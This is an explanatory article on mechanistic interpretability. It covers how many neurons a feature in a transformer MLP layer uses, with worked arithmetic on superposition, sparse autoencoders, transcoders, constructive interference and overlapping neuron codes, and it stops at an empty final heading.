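# Features spread over many neurons and features built from a few: how they differ and how to measure it

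## Neurons, directions and the question of density

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers look for parts of the network that respond to recognisable properties of the input, then try to trace how those parts combine. They call such a property a feature. In a language model, a feature might be the language of a passage, a particular pair of words, or the model's position in a line of text.

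In the simplest case, one neuron (a hidden unit of the network) responds to one feature, so describing the neuron also describes the feature. Often the network instead represents a feature by a pattern over multiple neurons, perhaps ten or several hundred, each with its own weight. The question of density is how many neurons represent a feature, and what kind of explanation remains possible as that number grows.

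### One MLP layer, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain the neurons, process each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream.

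A plain MLP layer has three steps. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, used a typical size: a residual stream of 768 numbers and 3,072 hidden units. First comes the input projection. Each hidden unit *i* has its own list of 768 input weights, wᵢ, and the layer takes the dot product of those weights with the stream vector x, in many models adding a bias bᵢ:

zᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

Next the layer applies a nonlinear function to each of the 3,072 results separately. A common choice is the GELU, which multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z:

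aᵢ = GELU(zᵢ) = zᵢ Φ(zᵢ)

GELU turns an input of 2 into about 1.95 and an input of −2 into about −0.05. The older ReLU function passes positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes GELU as weighting inputs by their magnitude and ReLU as gating them by their sign. In practice, a GELU unit is a soft threshold. With a bias of −3, the weighted evidence in x has to add up to roughly 3 before the unit responds much.

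The output projection is the last step. Each unit has an output vector oᵢ of 768 numbers. The layer multiplies each vector by its unit's activation aᵢ and adds the sum, a₁o₁ + a₂o₂ + … + a₃₀₇₂o₃₀₇₂, to the residual stream.

Most recent open models use a gated version of this layer, one of several that Shazeer tested. A gated unit has two sets of input weights. One gives a gate value gᵢ, the other a linear value uᵢ, and the activation is their product after the gate has gone through a nonlinearity:

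aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ) × uᵢ

Swish is another smooth variant of ReLU. The gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count equal. The gated layers predicted missing text better than the plain ones, but he offered no explanation for this. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied twelve models with gated neurons from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo, Yi and Gemma families. The Gemma models use GELU instead of Swish.

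Gating changes what a single neuron can do. With a gate value of 3 and a linear value of 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the linear value is −2 and the gate stays the same, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream where before it added it. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore count each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign. At high activations the neuron behaves almost like the plain product g × u, and since

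g × u = ¼ [(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

strong positive activations go with the sum of the neuron's two input vectors and strong negative ones with their difference. Each half of the neuron then has one input direction and one output direction, much as a plain neuron does.

The word "neuron" usually means the number aᵢ, taken after the nonlinearity (and after the product, if there is one) and before the output projection. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), on models that handle images and text, and *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), on models of protein sequences, both use this definition. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) instead uses the gate value after its nonlinearity but before the product. That number lacks the sign that the linear value supplies, so results under the two conventions are not directly comparable.

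The size of a circuit, a small set of units that suffices for some behaviour, depends heavily on where in the MLP the units are measured. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject. They tested each candidate by ablation, replacing the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average over a dataset and checking whether the model still preferred the right verb form. (Zero ablation, a cruder variant, uses zero instead of the average.) Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the output projection, as neurons. Circuits made of those coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made of the activations aᵢ.

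### Why the neuron axes are special

A list of activations is a vector, and one can describe a vector in many coordinate systems. Counting the neurons in a feature makes sense only if there is some reason to prefer the coordinate system with one axis per neuron.

Inside the MLP layer the choice of basis matters, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose two hidden units have inputs (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). So rotating the hidden layer before the nonlinearity and undoing the rotation afterwards changes what the network computes. For GELU, *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) shows formally that the layer's only linear symmetries are permutations, which renumber the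 neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a coordinate system a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for its axes.

The residual stream has no such axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) give the argument in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through a full weight matrix, so one could rotate the stream, and every matrix to match, without changing the function. The same holds for the output of an MLP layer, which goes straight into the stream and shares its coordinates. Arora and colleagues suspect that this is why their circuits shrank so much when they moved from MLP outputs to activations.

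The argument that the residual stream's axes are arbitrary does not fully hold in trained models. In large transformers, a few of its coordinates reach values up to 20 times those of any other, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out layer normalisation as the cause and found strong evidence against numerical precision. That left Adam, the standard training algorithm, as the most likely cause, because it rescales the update of each weight separately. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent and the effect disappeared, though only in a small model of 12 million parameters. Unlike the special coordinates of the hidden layer, which come from the architecture, those of the residual stream therefore seem to be a by-product of training.

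A privileged basis gives features a reason to line up with neurons. It does not force them to.

### Directions, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers usually work on the assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction, which is a vector d with one weight for each neuron. When the feature is present with strength f, it adds f × d to the layer's activations, and the contributions of different features add up. Suppose d has length 1. If one neuron carries the whole feature, its weight is 1 and all the others are 0. If 400 neurons carry the feature in equal parts, each weight is 0.05, which looks negligible by itself.

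Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to more than one feature. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are not at right angles to one another. This causes interference, because a feature that is present makes features with overlapping directions look slightly present too. Interference does less harm when features are rare, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together, and a nonlinearity can filter out the small false signals. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this tradeoff in toy networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and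 recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features were made rarer, it represented more than two, with some interference between them.

Superposition is a hypothesis about the cause of polysemanticity, which is an observed property of neurons, but polysemanticity can occur without superposition. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features, each with a different correct next token. The model's average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires only for feature A, and about 0.7 if it fires for either A or B. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

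Superposition also doesn't determine how many neurons each feature uses. A layer of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs, so each of 4,950 features could in principle have its own pair. This would be heavy superposition with only two neurons per feature. The same layer could instead represent each feature as a pattern over all 100 neurons. Both arrangements are compatible with the superposition hypothesis, so density has to be measured separately.

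### Learned dictionaries, and the two directions of a feature

To look for features that do not coincide with neurons, researchers train a second, auxiliary network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector of activations a, converts it into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds the original from them:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · (a − b) + cⱼ)

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b and cⱼ are learned offsets. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises large total feature strength, which keeps the number of active features low. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. Because the SAEs worked directly on the neuron activations, each learned direction dⱼ is a list of 512 neuron weights, from which one can read the feature's density.

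A transcoder has nearly the same form, but it takes the *input* of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's *output*, again through a few active features at a time, so that it can stand in for the layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed it in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* to trace computation through an MLP without going through its neurons. Both vectors of a transcoder feature lie in the residual stream, so neither is a list of neuron weights. To test whether a feature corresponds to a single neuron, one compares its two vectors with the input and output weights of every neuron in the layer. If both closely match those of the same neuron, Shabalin and Piotrowski call it a neuron feature.

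In both kinds of dictionary, a feature has an encoder direction e, which determines how strongly it is active, and a decoder direction d, which it contributes when active. The two should differ when features overlap, as an example with two neurons and two features shows. Let feature 1 have the direction (1, 0), so that it lies wholly on the first neuron, and feature 2 the direction (0.6, 0.8). If only feature 2 is present, with strength 1, the activations are (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product with feature 1's own direction is 0.6, even though feature 1 is absent. Using (1, −0.75) as feature 1's encoder direction instead gives 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2.

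Feature 1 in this example uses one neuron if one looks at how the layer represents it, and two if one looks at how to detect it. With hundreds of overlapping features the correction can involve a great many neurons. A count of neurons therefore has to state which direction it refers to. (With more features than neurons no choice of encoder cancels all the interference, and the threshold has to absorb what remains.)

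### Three things called "dense"

Papers on learned features use "dense" and "sparse" for at least three different quantities.

Density can mean the number of neurons with appreciable weight in a feature's direction. Dunefsky and colleagues use "dense" this way when they say that SAE features tend to be dense linear combinations of many neurons. Such a feature is neuron-dense, and one built from a single neuron or about ten is neuron-sparse.

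Density can also mean how often a feature fires. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call an SAE feature dense if it is active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Some of the dense features they found track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant nearly everywhere. Their SAEs decompose the residual stream, which has no neurons to count, so their results concern only firing frequency. How often a feature fires can be independent of how many neurons it involves. For example, a single neuron may fire on half of all tokens, while a pattern over 500 neurons may appear once in a million.

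Density can also refer to how many units are active at once. An MLP layer is dense in this sense, since most of its neurons have some nonzero activation on any token. A dictionary is sparse. For example, some of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained hold a million features and allow 64 of them to be active on a token. This number is usually called L0. It describes the dictionary as a whole, and a low L0 does not guarantee that any individual feature involves few neurons.

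The question of density concerns only the number of neurons in a direction.

### Nanda's question

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who wrote the transcoder paper with two colleagues, raised the question of density in 2023, after replicating the SAE results of Bricken and colleagues. He was puzzled by what the nonlinearities in an MLP layer do as steps in an algorithm. He had little trouble explaining a single GELU neuron. A neuron for French text, for example, adds up evidence that the text is French and fires once the total exceeds a threshold set by the bias. He thought the same explanation might extend to a group of fewer than ten neurons that all push the same way when the feature is present. But he had no way to reason about features that are "dense-ish in the neuron basis", and by his rough count most of the features his SAE had learned were of that sort.

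A feature is harder to trace through an MLP layer when it is spread over many neurons. With a feature on one neuron, one can ask what pushes the input over that neuron's threshold. Spreading the feature over 300 neurons brings in 300 thresholds, each applied to a different weighted sum of the input, and most of those neurons presumably respond to other things as well. Dunefsky and colleagues built transcoders partly because following an SAE feature through an MLP layer may mean accounting for an infeasible number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Shabalin and Piotrowski, writing in October 2026, found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, which narrows the problem. They list as a limitation that they have no method for understanding diffuse combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons.

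## How about ten neurons can add up to one feature

A neuron fires when its weighted inputs add up to more than its threshold, whichever inputs contribute, so quite different inputs can make the same neuron fire. For example, a ReLU neuron might respond to the phrase "hot dog" in a layer where attention has already brought in the previous word. It has an input weight of 2 on "the previous word is *hot*", another of 2 on "this word is *dog*", and a bias of −3. Either word alone gives a total of −1, which ReLU sets to zero, while both together give 1. If the neuron also has weights of 2 on *red* as the previous word and *tape* as the current one, it fires just as strongly on "red tape", "red dog" and "hot tape".

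This neuron's activation doesn't identify which phrase occurred, but a second neuron helps. Suppose the second neuron has the same weights on *hot* and *dog*, but otherwise responds to *square* and *root*. "Hot dog" makes both neurons fire, so their activations sum to 2. "Red tape" and "square root" each make only one neuron fire, for a sum of 1. A threshold of 1.5 on the sum distinguishes "hot dog" from the other two phrases, which neither neuron can do alone.

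This is constructive interference, in which several neurons contribute in the same direction when a feature is present but their responses to other things do not coincide. It also occurs in real language models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports three polysemantic neurons whose summed activation separates "social security" almost perfectly from other text.

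### The arithmetic

Suppose ten neurons each output 1 whenever feature A is present. When A is absent, each still outputs 1 on 5 per cent of inputs because of its other triggers, and 0 on the rest. Suppose also that these false responses are independent across neurons.

One neuron used as a detector for A gives false alarms on 5 per cent of inputs. Now average all ten, and count A as present when the average reaches one half. The average is 1 whenever A is present, so the detector never misses. A false alarm requires at least five of the ten neurons to fire by chance on the same input. The probability that exactly k of them do is

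C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of ten. For k = 5 this is 252 × 0.0000003125 × 0.774, or about 0.00006. Larger values of k add little, and the total comes to about 0.006 per cent, or one input in roughly 16,000. That is nearly 800 times better than one neuron. Much of the gain comes early: three neurons under the same rule give 0.7 per cent, and five give 0.12 per cent.

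The result leans heavily on independence. If each neuron's false responses have variance σ² and any two neurons have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n neurons is

(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This shrinks towards zero as neurons are added if ρ = 0, but levels off at ρσ² if ρ is positive.

Suppose an unrelated feature B occurs on 1 per cent of inputs and activates all ten neurons. Each neuron's other false responses remain independent and are just rare enough that it still fires falsely 5 per cent of the time. The correlation between any two neurons is only about 0.19, but the detector now gives a false alarm every time B occurs, so its false-alarm rate rises from 0.006 per cent to 1 per cent. Using a thousand neurons that all respond to B would not lower that rate.

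Negative weights can do even more damage. If the ten independent neurons all respond to A but three have a weight of −1, the sum when A is present is 7 − 3 = 4 instead of 10. The noise is as large as before, because independent errors accumulate whatever their sign. With the threshold again at half the signal, false alarms occur on 3.9 per cent of inputs, so ten neurons do barely better than one.

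| Detector for A | False alarms |
|---|---|
| One neuron | 5% |
| Ten independent neurons | 0.006% |
| Ten neurons that share a trigger occurring on 1% of inputs | 1.0% |
| Ten independent neurons, three with negative weights | 3.9% |

A negative weight does harm here because the neuron also responds to A, but it can help on a neuron that ignores A. For example, we could add an eleventh neuron that fires only on B and give it a weight of −6. When B occurs alone, the sum then drops from 10 to 4, below the threshold of 5, so the false alarm disappears. However, the detector now misses A whenever B occurs with it.

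### One feature or several

Constructive interference is only one possible reason a classifier might need three neurons to recognise something. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a feature for living female soccer players. A model might have one neuron for people who are alive, one for women and one for soccer. Together the three would identify the group well, though none could alone, and none of them need be polysemantic.

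Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes composition from superposition, using coloured shapes as an example. In a compositional code, a green square activates a neuron for green and a neuron for square, so one can explain each neuron separately and then combine the explanations. In a code that uses superposition, neurons A and B might add up to green while D and E add up to square. Each sum has a simple meaning, but no neuron on its own stands for a colour or a shape.

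A third arrangement is a union, such as an "athlete" feature made up of one neuron for each sport. Gurnee and colleagues note that a union is easy to recognise because only one of its neurons fires for any given athlete. Composition is harder to tell from superposition this way because the neurons fire together in both cases, so one has to look at what else each neuron responds to.

Olah also argues that using one strategy leaves less room for the other. Four neurons could represent six colours, using a different pair for each, as long as only one colour appears at a time. If two colours with no neuron in common appear together, all four neurons fire, and the other four colours seem to be present too.

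### Feature channel coding

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) use this kind of sharing to explain how a layer computes. They assign each feature a code, a small set of neurons that may overlap with other features' codes. Every input the feature depends on has positive weights to the neurons in that code, and each of those neurons does the whole computation separately.

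Suppose the feature is "x₃ and x₆", where each input is 0 or 1, and its code consists of neurons 4 and 10. Both inputs get a weight of 1 on those two neurons and 0 on all others, and each neuron has a bias of −1. Each then computes

ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1)

which is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The next layer reads the feature from the two neurons together.

In the same example, the codes for "x₂ and x₄" and "x₇ and x₉" share neuron 2. If x₂ and x₇ are on, neuron 2 receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and fires, although neither pair is complete. That false response is half of a full signal with two neurons per code, and would be a sixth with six. Larger codes reduce the effect of each false response, but they also fill up the layer and cause more overlaps. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) reports related experiments on Boolean tasks, where spreading the same number of nonzero weights over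 more neurons reduced the interference between features, which supports the role of overlap.

Adler and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds such codes. They gave a small network 16 Boolean inputs, 16 hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The inputs formed eight pairs, and the correct output was "true" if both members of at least one pair were on. After training, they sorted the weight matrix by pair and kept the neurons with positive weights on the output. In every remaining neuron, the two members of a pair had nearly identical weights. For example, the pair x₃ and x₁₁ had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and the pair x₉ and x₁₃ on neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. These neurons also had clearly negative biases, as the construction requires.

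Neuron 4 belongs to the codes of four different pairs. It responds much the same way to x₃ and x₁₁, which are a pair, as to x₃ and x₄, which are not. The other neurons distinguish the two cases, because a true pair activates every neuron in its code. The code for x₃ and x₁₁ has six neurons, whereas x₃ and x₄ have only neurons 0 and 4 in common.

The trained network also uses negative weights, which the simple construction lacks. Neuron 3 has positive input weights for both x₃ and x₄ and a negative output weight, so it cancels much of the false signal from neurons 0 and 4. Its input weights for the true pair, x₃ and x₁₁, have opposite signs, so it contributes little for that pair. Adler and colleagues call such neurons negative witnesses. They correspond to the eleventh neuron in the arithmetic above, which subtracts on false alarms and is mostly inactive when the feature is present.

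The network had sixteen neurons for eight features, so it could have given each feature its own neuron, but it used overlapping codes. Adler and colleagues conjecture that training is more likely to find a solution with overlap because many more solutions have overlap than don't. Whatever the reason, a feature spread over six neurons is not evidence that the layer had run out of neurons.

A harder version of the task shows where the codes run out. Adler and colleagues used features that depend on four inputs each, and increased their number while the layer stayed the same size. With 64 neurons and four features, each feature had about 14 code neurons. One can estimate how this number must fall. About half of the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of the input weights on those neurons are positive. (If all of them were positive, a neuron could not tell four inputs of one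 feature from four inputs of different features.) Each code neuron uses up four positive weights, so with j neurons, ℓ inputs and k features, the average code has at most about

(j/2) × (ℓ/2) ÷ 4k = jℓ / 16k

neurons. For 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 features this gives 2, almost exactly what the trained networks had. Errors began to appear once the average dropped below a value between 1.5 and 2, which happened around the point where features became as numerous as neurons. The networks found no other method to fall back on. As Adler and colleagues acknowledge, this means that these particular networks do not really achieve superposition.

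Adler and colleagues' closest match to "about ten neurons" comes from a network trained to decide whether a string of 128 bits contains four ones in a row. The network had 128 hidden neurons and used an average of 12.8 code neurons for each possible position of the pattern, with an average overlap of 2.35. To test how much of the network's behaviour the codes explain, they ignored its output and checked only whether the neurons of each code were active enough. This gave 6.8 per cent false positives and 7.7 per cent false negatives, against 0.7 and 1.7 per cent for the network itself. It also recovered the exact set of positions for 83 per cent of inputs, although the network had never had to report positions. The codes therefore account for most of the computation. The test left out the negative witnesses, which probably explains part of the difference in error rates.

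### When training finds small codes, and when it does not

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, found small codes in a network that really does have more features than neurons. The network has 100 inputs, about two of which are nonzero at a time, and has to output the ReLU of each input using a hidden layer of 50 neurons.

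With the usual squared-error loss, the network computed half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim instead used the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors much more than many small ones, the network computed all 100 features about equally well. Each feature then had large positive weights on five to seven neurons and slightly negative weights on the others, and each neuron helped compute ten to twelve features.

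To check this description, they took the activation values that feature i produces on its own neurons and placed them on the neurons of feature j. For every pair of features with equally long codes, the strongest output was j. So the choice of neurons, rather than the exact activation values, identifies the feature. They also rebuilt the network from its list of codes and three numbers: one weight for neurons inside a code, one for neurons outside it, and one scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was only 1.13 times that of the original.

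Sharing neurons causes visible errors in this network's outputs. When a feature is active, some of its signal leaks through the shared neurons into the outputs of inactive features. The network keeps this leakage small by shrinking all its outputs, which makes the outputs of active features too low.

A similar task can lead to the opposite arrangement. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute "x and y" for all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, typically with 1,000 neurons and three inputs on at a time. Every neuron in these networks contributes to every output. Each input weight is either around 0.1 or around −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the output adds the neurons whose two weights match and subtracts those whose weights differ. The result is zero if only one of the two inputs is on, and positive if both are. Any other active inputs add noise, which averages out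 over hundreds of neurons.

Newgas saw the same dense solution even when the layer had enough neurons to give each pair its own. He had restricted the number of neurons but not the number of output weights, which made it easy for each output to read from many neurons. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the solutions small networks learn depend on their architecture and loss. Toy networks can therefore show that codes of five to thirteen neurons are possible and that training sometimes finds them, but finding out whether a language model uses them requires examples from language models.

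### "Red" in Gemma 3 4B

Shabalin and Piotrowski describe one candidate in detail. They prompted Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google, to translate the Russian word *красное*, and it answered "red". They then examined which units in layer 22 contributed to the answer.

Three neurons stood out, and each fires on other words as well as "red". Neuron 5039 also fires on "transparent", "visible" and "display". Neuron 7405 fires on colour words in general and on the word "color". Neuron 10102 fires on words that sound or look alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". Ablations and the connections between units both indicate that neurons 5039 and 7405 together push the model towards "red".

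A transcoder trained on this layer had two features, 28197 and 29081, whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". Neither was a close copy of a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried to rebuild each feature's decoder direction as a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors. They chose the neurons by orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy fitting method, and obtained these neurons and weights:

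| Neuron | Fires on | Activation on the prompt | Weight in feature 28197 | Weight in feature 29081 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5039 | "red", "transparent", "visible" | 5.31 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 7405 | colour words | 8.00 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 10102 | "red", "ted", "teddy" | 1.40 | none | 0.21 |
| 10100 | "rid", "rig", "rip" | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 4137 | "R" | 0.90 | 0.09 | none |

For feature 28197, the four neurons together have a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. For feature 29081, the figures are 0.78 and 0.58. The squared cosine is the share of the decoder direction's squared length that the fit accounts for. By that measure, neuron 5039 accounts for 53 per cent of feature 28197 and all four neurons account for 72 per cent, leaving over a quarter unexplained.

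The list makes sense as constructive interference, because the neurons all respond to "red" but differ in their other triggers. Neuron 5039 could indicate either redness or transparency, and the colour neuron resolves the ambiguity. The minor neurons tend to respond to words that start with "r" or sound like "red". Part of the example may be closer to composition in Olah's sense, though, because neuron 7405 looks like a fairly ordinary colour neuron.

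This case is weak evidence, as Shabalin and Piotrowski themselves say. They used an older transcoder, which they had trained at a different point in the model from those in their main comparisons. Features 28197 and 29081 fire together on the prompt, so they may be parts of one more complicated structure rather than distinct features. When the researchers repeated the analysis with Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Gemma models, the circuit contained only features that correspond to the individual neurons, and one of these had the same mixture of "red" and "transparent" as neuron 5039. They say they are unsure how far the model itself represents the cleaner "red" feature. The fit also covers only the decoder direction, so it does not show that the same four neurons determine when the feature is active.

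### Checking a list of ten neurons

Even an uncertain list like this one is specific enough to test. A researcher can look up what each neuron fires on, calculate how much it contributes, predict the effect of removing it, and then remove it to check the prediction.

The contributions are exact. Since each neuron adds its own term aᵢoᵢ to the layer's output, neuron i contributes

aᵢ × (oᵢ · d)

along an output direction d. These numbers add up to the layer's total effect in that direction (plus a constant, if the output has a bias). If ten neurons supply nearly all of the total, the list is nearly complete.

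A code of ten neurons is redundant, so it can still work after one is removed. In the idealised example, the sum is 10 when A is present, and the threshold is 5. Setting one neuron to zero lowers the sum to 9, so the detector still recognises A. Someone who removed each neuron in turn, restoring it before removing the next, and checked only whether the model still recognised A would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. If the explanation is right, removing the neurons cumulatively should lower the signal by a tenth of its original value each time, and recognition should fail with the sixth removal. Both are easy to check.

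The neurons in the "red" case have different roles, so removing each one should have a different effect. Removing the colour neuron, 7405, should make the model less sure that the answer is a colour. Removing neuron 5039 should weaken "red" in particular and leave other colours largely intact. If both removals had the same effect, the descriptions in the table would be wrong or incomplete, even if the weights were right.

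A neuron's contribution has to be measured because its description can mislead, as another experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski shows. They trained a smaller MLP to imitate layer 17 of the same model. In the original layer, neuron 4300 fires on opening brackets in parenthetical asides. The smaller MLP has no close copy of this neuron, but on tokens where neuron 4300 is strongly active, the smaller MLP's output still shifts in that neuron's direction, by a total of +1.8. The shift came from neurons for dashes, for commas and line breaks, and for digits, each only weakly aligned with neuron 4300. A neuron that fires on opening brackets before citations seemed the obvious candidate, but it contributed −6.2, which is in the opposite direction. A few neurons still explained the shift, but they were different from the ones their descriptions would have suggested.

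## What changes when hundreds of neurons carry the feature

A thousand neurons that respond weakly to a feature can signal it as reliably as ten that respond strongly. Suppose each neuron's activation varies with a standard deviation of 1 for reasons unrelated to the feature, mainly its responses to other things. The feature raises each activation by 1 on average in a ten-neuron code, but by only 0.1 in a thousand-neuron code.

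If n neurons each shift by δ and their unrelated variation is independent, their sum shifts by nδ and has a standard deviation of √n. The separation between "present" and "absent", in standard deviations, is therefore

nδ / √n = √n × δ

This gives √10 × 1 ≈ 3.16 for the ten neurons and √1000 × 0.1 ≈ 3.16 for the thousand. If the variation is normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the two averages misclassifies 5.7 per cent of inputs in both codes. A later layer that uses only the sum gets the same information either way, but a researcher who looks at individual neurons will find a signal ten times weaker, relative to its variation, in the thousand-neuron code.

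### What one neuron still shows

Removing one neuron from the ten-neuron code reduces the separation by about 5 per cent, to √9 = 3, and raises the error rate from 5.7 to 6.7 per cent. Removing one from the thousand-neuron code reduces the separation by 0.05 per cent and raises the error rate from 5.69 to 5.70 per cent. Ablating the thousand neurons one at a time would therefore give a thousand results close to zero, even though removing all of them would destroy the feature. Removing any 750 of the thousand neurons would halve the separation.

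The usual way to describe a neuron is to list the inputs on which it fires most strongly. Suppose the feature is present on 1 per cent of inputs, and we look at the inputs on which a neuron is more than three standard deviations above its usual level. In the ten-neuron code, 15 per cent of those inputs contain the feature, so a careful reader might notice it, but in the thousand-neuron code only 1.4 per cent do. A list of twenty such inputs from the thousand-neuron code has a three-in-four chance of containing no example of the feature. If we apply the same test to the sum of all the neurons, 81 per cent of the selected inputs contain the feature in both codes.

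| | Ten neurons, shift of 1 | A thousand neurons, shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined separation | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Separation lost with one neuron | 5% | 0.05% |
| Feature's share of one neuron's strongest inputs | 15% | 1.4% |
| Feature's share of the sum's strongest inputs | 81% | 81% |

With enough data, one can still detect the weak shift. Showing that a neuron's average differs by four standard errors takes about 32 inputs with the feature and 32 without it if the shift is 1, and about 3,200 of each if the shift is 0.1. But this would only show that the neuron is slightly more active than usual when the feature is present, which is probably also true of many other features. An explanation of the thousand-neuron code has to describe how the weights across the population relate to the feature and why the neurons' other responses cancel in the sum.

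Correlated variation does not average out, and it harms the larger code more. A correlation of just 0.01 between any two neurons lowers the separation of the ten-neuron code from 3.16 to 3.03, but that of the thousand-neuron code from 3.16 to 0.95. Adding more neurons with the same small shift could not raise the larger code's separation above 1. Mixed signs can prevent this loss. If the feature raises half of the activations and lowers the other half, the readout subtracts the second half from the first, and variation common to all the neurons cancels. Variation that follows the feature's own pattern of signs does not cancel, and it occurs when another feature has an overlapping direction.

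### What the nonlinearities do in a large sum

A single ReLU neuron's output bends sharply at its threshold. In a large population, other features also shift the neurons' inputs, so at any moment some neurons are well above the threshold and others well below it. Adding a small δ to each neuron's input raises the output of those above the threshold by δ and doesn't change the output of those below.

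To make this exact, suppose a neuron's input varies normally around its threshold with a standard deviation of 1. When the feature adds δ, the average activation is

φ(δ) + δΦ(δ) ≈ 0.40 + 0.5δ + 0.20δ²

where φ is the normal density and Φ the probability that a standard normal variable falls below δ. For δ = 0.1 the average rises by 0.052, of which the linear term supplies 0.050. For δ = 1 it rises by 0.68, of which the linear term supplies 0.5. So the bend accounts for about 4 per cent of the response to a weak push and 27 per cent of the response to a strong one. A thousand neurons that each receive a weak push together behave almost like a linear layer that halves the feature. In that case, the answer to Nanda's question about what the nonlinearities are doing for such a feature is "very little".

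The small quadratic term can still be useful, because a later layer can combine the neurons so that the linear terms cancel. If two features push a neuron by u and v, the term (u + v)² contains 2uv, which is nonzero only when both are present. The dense networks that Newgas trained to compute "x and y" for every pair of inputs work in a similar way. For any two inputs, the hidden neurons fall into four groups according to their two weights. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring all other inputs, the activations are:

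| Inputs that are on | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 | Combined output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combined output is four times the sum of the first and last groups minus the two middle groups. This output is an exact "and" of the two inputs, though no single group computes "and". Neurons in the first group, for example, also respond to either input alone. With different output weights, the same neurons compute "exactly one of the two is on" instead. Determining which function the network computes therefore requires both the neurons' responses and the weights the next layer applies to them.

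Computing something in this way takes many more neurons than passing a feature on. The useful signal is proportional to δ², while the noise stays the same size, and averaging over n neurons reduces the noise only by a factor of √n. If δ is small and falls by a factor of ten, passing the feature on takes a hundred times as many neurons, but computing an "and" takes ten thousand times as many. This is consistent with Newgas's estimate that the error variance is proportional to s²/d, where s is the number of inputs that are on and d is the number of neurons. Each input's push is roughly 1/√s of the total variation, and dividing by the fourth power of that ratio gives the s².

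### Computing more functions than there are neurons

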